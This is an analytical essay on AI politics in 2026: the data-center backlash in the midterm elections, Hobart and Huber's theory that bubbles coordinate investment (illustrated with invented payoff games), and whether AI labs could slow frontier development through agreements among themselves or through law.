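There was also a smaller right-wing campaign. Hashim and colleagues mention that a Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats for their links to data centers, and that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state senate contest after the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, according to the advocacy group Encode AI.

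Hobart's essay doesn't mention data centers, yet they were the main target of the backlash. Merchant counts 41 local ballot measures about data centers, and voters chose to stop or restrict construction in all but one. Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) that people complained about farmland, water and electricity bills. They would have had the same complaints even if no founder had mentioned extinction, because the labs would have needed the same buildings. Much of the backlash therefore had little to do with the labs' honesty.

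It is also unclear how many votes AI changed. In a New York Times/Siena poll before the election, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as their most important issue, while 22% named the economy. In another poll, which Hiscott and Hendrycks cite, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more people said the same of corruption and the cost of living. Both results can be true because a voter can have several grievances and rank AI low among them. Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

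The campaign money is similarly hard to interpret. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI super PACs spent $250 million and that their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. But crypto groups account for about $170 million of that spending, according to White's later post, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), so the result may be less of a victory for people whose jobs will soon be automated than it looks. Leading the Future, the super PAC that had led the attack on Bores, entered only one competitive race in November, in South Carolina, and lost it in a terrible year for Republicans. Bores had lost his primary in June, but only by a few thousand votes, and an ally told Axios that he had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign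 trail*, 2026).

Trump had given AI the political home that Hobart thought it lacked. On September 13 he said that guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for the warnings. A day later he called the fears a hoax, accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also praised AI and data centers as the greatest engine of economic development in history. His message combined growth with an enemy, as Hobart's essay had proposed, but many Republican candidates didn't want it. Superville and Tang wrote that politicians in both parties were already running away from data centers.

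After the defeat Trump sounded milder, as Reuters reported on November 9 in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Ten days later he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements". Reports differ on whether he then rejected "globalist regulation", as in Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026), or "robust regulation", as in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on White House pool reports. Only the first version leaves room for strict American rules. Either way, his tone had changed more than his policy, and he had accepted some need for regulation even before he started talking about a hoax.

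It is still unclear whether Hobart is right that a technocratic approach can no longer work. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, which would be fairly technocratic. But Democrats won without agreeing on AI, and a candidate can campaign against a data center without having any view on how to test a model. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, think the pressure to deliver will probably divide the party.

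## Bubbles, competition and whether AI development can be slowed

Investors could slow AI down faster than voters could, because the labs depend on outside money and investors might lose interest. Hobart raised this possibility in November 2025, and his view of it comes from the theory of bubbles in *Boom*.

### Two kinds of bubble

Hobart and Huber classify bubbles by what investors believe about the future, whereas the usual definition of a bubble is a market where prices have risen far above what the assets are worth. In a mean-reversion bubble, investors expect existing patterns to continue. The subprime mortgage boom of the 2000s is the standard example. In an inflection bubble, according to a passage of *Boom* reproduced in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*, "investors decide that the future will be meaningfully different from the past". Dot-com investors, for example, saw Amazon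 as a store with unlimited shelf space that could recommend something to each customer, rather than as a slightly better bookshop.

Hobart and Huber think inflection bubbles do less harm than other bubbles, partly because they involve less debt. In *Why financial booms and busts are the key to our progress*, a late 2024 Lux Capital interview with both of them, Huber says bubbles built on more of the same often involve borrowed money. When the borrowers fail, they can bring down their banks. Quinn and Turner, in *Boom and Bust*, cite estimates that banking crises since 1970 have cost 15% to 25% of a year's GDP.

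But a boom can combine the beliefs of one kind of bubble with the debts of the other. The telecom companies of the late 1990s were right that the internet would change the world, but many went bankrupt because they had borrowed too much to lay cable. AI investors also expect a very different future, and by October 2025 data center builders were borrowing more and more, according to the Reuters column *There's no such thing as a 'good' bubble*.

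### How a shared belief gets things built

AI needs power stations, chip factories, data centers and software, and each is worth much less without the others. In an essay for The Economist, which the hosts of TBPN read out before interviewing him, Hobart gives the example of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If TSMC builds very expensive factories and AI labs then decide they have spent enough, the factories have no customers. If TSMC doesn't believe in AI and builds too few, Nvidia can't ship enough chips and everything slows down.

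A game with invented numbers shows why belief matters. A chip maker and a power company each decide whether to build. Each cell lists the chip maker's profit, then the power company's, in billions of dollars.

| | Power company builds | Power company waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip maker builds** | 5, 5 | −8, 0 |
| **Chip maker waits** | 0, −8 | 0, 0 |

If both companies build, neither wants to back out, because 5 is better than 0. If both wait, neither wants to build alone and lose 8. Both outcomes are stable, so the companies can stay stuck waiting for years even though both would be better off building. Building makes sense only for a company that is at least 62% sure the other will build too. It is harder to justify when four companies all need one another. A company that is 85% sure of each of the other three is only about 61% sure that all three will build, if their decisions are independent.

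Now suppose each company thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will build, so both wait. Then a mania convinces them that building together would earn each of them 24 instead of 5. With that payoff, a 25% chance that the other will build is enough to justify building, so both build, and each makes 5. They greatly overestimated the profits, but they are still richer than if both had waited. This is what Hobart and Huber mean when they call bubbles "coordinating mechanisms".

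The same mania can also ruin the companies. If the technology disappoints and building together really loses each of them 3, they will still build, because they expect a payoff of 24. The game shows how exaggerated hopes get things built, but not whether those things are worth building.

Hobart's favorite historical case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Microsoft wrote software too demanding for existing computers because it trusted Intel to deliver faster chips, and Intel designed chips that only future software would need. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* calls the claim that Moore's law was self-fulfilling mostly false, and points to Wright's law, the tendency of costs to fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. If that is right, chips would have improved with experience whatever anyone expected. The two explanations are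 compatible, though, since companies that expect demand to grow will produce more and so gain experience sooner.

Bubbles also have a more conventional economic defense. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of new ideas between 1948 and 2001, while the rest went to others, mostly consumers. Companies therefore do less research than would be good for society, and Morck (2021) suggests that stock market manias may help offset this shortfall, even though many investors lose money. But this argument assumes that the effects on everyone else are good. If a new AI model adds to a risk of catastrophe and its maker doesn't compensate the people exposed to it, companies may already be investing too much, and a mania makes that worse.

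### Problems with the theory

Investors in the middle of a boom can't easily know which kind they are in. Hobart and Huber partly admit this when they write that a mania's delusions are more rational than they look, "if only with hindsight". The Reuters column accuses them of ignoring how bad the busts were. British railway shares had fallen 85% on average by January 1850, and the American railroad crash of 1873 began a depression that lasted the rest of the decade.

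The historian William Quinn told Harford that Britain's rail network was very inefficiently designed because a bubble had paid for it, and that this still causes problems today. Much of continental Europe planned its railways centrally, so a bubble isn't always the only way to get infrastructure built.

Hobart's Economist essay answers a different complaint well, that people should sell once they see signs of a bubble. Newspapers were already calling internet shares crazy in 1995, yet even at its 2002 low the Nasdaq 100 was 40% higher than it had been when they said so. This is useful to an investor deciding when to sell, but it doesn't show that society gained from the boom.

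Another problem is that *Boom* defines bubbles broadly. Besides financial manias, it includes the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program and groups of people who mostly listen to one another. Bayesian Investor thinks the claim that bubbles are good is somewhat true, partly because the book redefines the word in ways that help make the claim true. The Manhattan Project had a government budget and a single customer, so it didn't need thousands of speculators to overestimate their profits. Its success is much better evidence for spending a lot of money quickly on one goal than for speculation. The New Atlantis notes that the book says little about the Dutch tulip mania or Theranos, the blood-testing company that turned to fraud when its technology didn't work.

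The most serious objection for AI risk concerns closed groups. The New Atlantis reviewer reads the book as saying that people in a bubble can stop trying to persuade outsiders and act on what they believe, which is an advantage if they are right. The reviewer warns that a reader could easily end up helping the next Theranos keep up appearances. Hobart told Lux Capital there should be more people like Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes, meaning people whose well-funded projects fail completely, though he hoped the next one would not lie about life-saving treatments. But a lab that wrongly believes its model is safe could hurt people who never invested in it.

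*Boom* finds such a group among the employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who accept the build-it-first argument and feel that hardly anyone else understands AI. Hobart and Huber think the tension between fearing the end of the world and feeling able to prevent it produces great technology. They may well be right, but that doesn't show whether the technology is safe.

The labs are less closed than Theranos was, however. In an interview with City Journal before the book came out, Hobart described accelerationists working beside people who wish there were a practical way to pause AI. Both groups want to see what comes next, and the worried ones also want to track how fast AI is advancing. A lab with critics inside is more likely to notice its mistakes. But in Hobart's account the critics also help ship the next model, which he presents as one way a bubble gets more work out of people.

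### The crash Hobart worries about

Hobart is relaxed about investors losing money. He said in the Lux Capital interview that if $600 billion had gone into AI and produced very little, America would be $600 billion poorer, but it is so rich that this would be "a wash after a couple of years".

A year later the hosts of TBPN asked Hobart what scared him about the AI boom, and suggested debt. He was less concerned about that. One risk, he said, was that companies, regulators and investors might decide after a crash that AI was too financially dangerous to touch. Something similar happened to internet companies after 2000, but Mark Zuckerberg could still start Facebook on a laptop in a dorm room. AI needs so much capital that if investors give up on it, "progress actually stops".

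Some safety advocates want to stop progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. Hobart didn't mention a pause in that part of the interview, so the comparison is an inference. His reasons for counting a halt as a loss are clearer elsewhere. He told City Journal that he was "not a huge believer" in existential risks from AI, though he tried to take them seriously. He told Lux Capital that the actual existential risk for a modern civilization was to keep repeating what works while slowly using up some fixed resource. Someone who believes both things will naturally see a halt as mostly a loss. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is much higher could hope for a crash while agreeing with Hobart about its effects.

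They would probably be disappointed. Hobart also described what would survive a crash. Power companies would still finish many of the plants they had ordered, because gas turbine makers can insist on payment even from customers who regret the purchase. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, worries that AI chips will leave little of lasting value because companies write them off over about five years. Hobart replies that old chips lose value mainly because new ones do more work for the same electricity. If new chips stopped coming, the old ones would stay useful for longer, and with cheaper power they could provide very cheap AI at the level it had already reached.

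So the most advanced models would stop improving while existing ones spread. That might reassure people who fear superintelligence, but not those who worry about hackers or jobs. Labs short of money would also have less to spend on safety research. And if *Boom* is right, the halt would not last. Bankrupt telecom companies left behind the cheap cable that made YouTube possible. Cheap power and idle data centers could start the next AI boom in the same way, at a time nobody had chosen.

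### One lab slowing down alone

Hobart's theory suggests that one lab's restraint would do little to slow AI development, although he doesn't say so. TSMC will keep building if it expects the other labs to buy its chips, and investors can move their money to a competitor. A supplier that nobody can easily replace, such as TSMC, has much more power over the pace, because every lab would be affected if it stopped expanding.

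A lab could still have an effect by changing what others expect. Hobart writes in the Economist essay that when OpenAI announces a big expansion, it is telling programmers, lawyers and everyone else to prepare for better models. If OpenAI announced that it was stopping because its models had become too dangerous, some of those people would presumably change their plans too. A short stop is possible. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had paused its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

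The downside of a longer stop depends on whether AI is a race that somebody can win. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts that it is. He argues that nobody won the race for electricity, cars or computers in any lasting sense. Some inventors got rich, and every developed country ended up with the technology. If AI is like that, a country two years behind has slightly worse AI, so it has room for some caution. Alexander makes an exception for AI that rapidly improves itself, where a six-month lead might be decisive. But he thinks the builders would then have no time to fix a model's faults before the next one arrived, so winning would be extremely dangerous. He objects to people who dismiss alignment because AI is an ordinary technology and then say the race leaves no time for it.

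This works better for countries than for companies. A country can buy or copy what it failed to invent, but a lab that falls six months behind may lose the customers and investors it needs to survive. The exception has also become harder to ignore since Alexander wrote. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

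### An agreement between the labs

Axios calls the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma. Hobart uses the same term for the problem that a bubble solves, saying that companies deluded in the right way "sort of escape the prisoner's dilemma". Strictly speaking, the investment game above isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because each company wants to build if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so trust alone can't help.

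The labs could be in either position. Suppose two labs each get 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race, while a lab that slows down alone gets 0. If racing against a lab that has slowed down is worth 5, both will race whatever each expects the other to do, and only an outside penalty can stop them. If it is worth only 3, each would rather slow down as long as the other does, so neither has a reason to go back to racing. But each must think the other is more than two-thirds likely to slow down, so they would need a way to check.

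A founder who believes that racing could kill everyone should not value winning very highly. If Hobart is right that the founders mean what they say, the labs' payoff from winning may be closer to 3 than to 5, and an agreement is more realistic than the prisoner's dilemma suggests. This is another inference, and it requires every important lab to place a low value on winning, because one competitor that would still rather win can ruin the agreement for the rest.

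The events of 2026 partly fit this hopeful version. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, meaning deliberate control of how fast the most advanced AI develops. They did not yet ask it to slow development. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped create common knowledge that the labs might need to coordinate. A bubble also creates common knowledge, because investors can see that others share their belief.

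In September the heads of major AI developers joined in, backing a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow the pace of development, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to set up a pacing agreement among themselves immediately.

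Such an agreement might be illegal. The Associated Press reported that on September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown already amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The claim is unproven, and speaking in favor of a slowdown is very different from signing a deal. But antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to produce less, and a promise to develop better models more slowly looks quite similar. The suit gives cautious company lawyers a reason to keep the labs from making the specific, checkable promises they would need to trust one another.

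They also haven't settled what to promise. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what pacing means in practice. He prefers it to a pause because he thinks a country that stops and later resumes from a worse position has blundered. A lab can easily support pacing while nobody has said which training run it would have to delay.

### Slowing AI by law

A legal limit would solve some of these problems. American labs would not have to trust one another if the government could punish a lab that broke the limit, and a lab that obeys the law is much safer from antitrust claims than one that makes a private deal. By the end of November, Amodei was proposing legislation with a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself, according to the outline in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

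Hobart's advice to governments favors more speed. In the Lux Capital interview he suggested special economic zones, and letting makers of advanced chips build first and face environmental review later, with a big fine if they wiped out a species. He said that in some fields a government should speed up gradually, rather than "floor it immediately", and see how fast it can go before there are problems. This has something in common with pacing, since both involve choosing a speed and watching what happens. But he would find the limit by running into problems, and people who fear a catastrophe want to stop well before the first big problem.

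Voters have found a cruder way to slow AI development, which is to refuse to allow data centers. If they do, chip makers and power companies have less reason to build for them, and each company's reluctance to invest discourages the others. After the November ballots, Stratechery (2026) discussed what it would mean if American opposition to building were permanent. Local bans can move construction elsewhere, and they block data centers regardless of whether they would be used for a dangerous training run or a harmless chatbot.

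The usual objection to any American law is that China would carry on. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) answer in *How to pace the US frontier* that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. This is plausible while Chinese labs are behind and copying, but less so as they catch up. Amodei still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so the US will probably need a deal with China. In September, China called the labs' proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.
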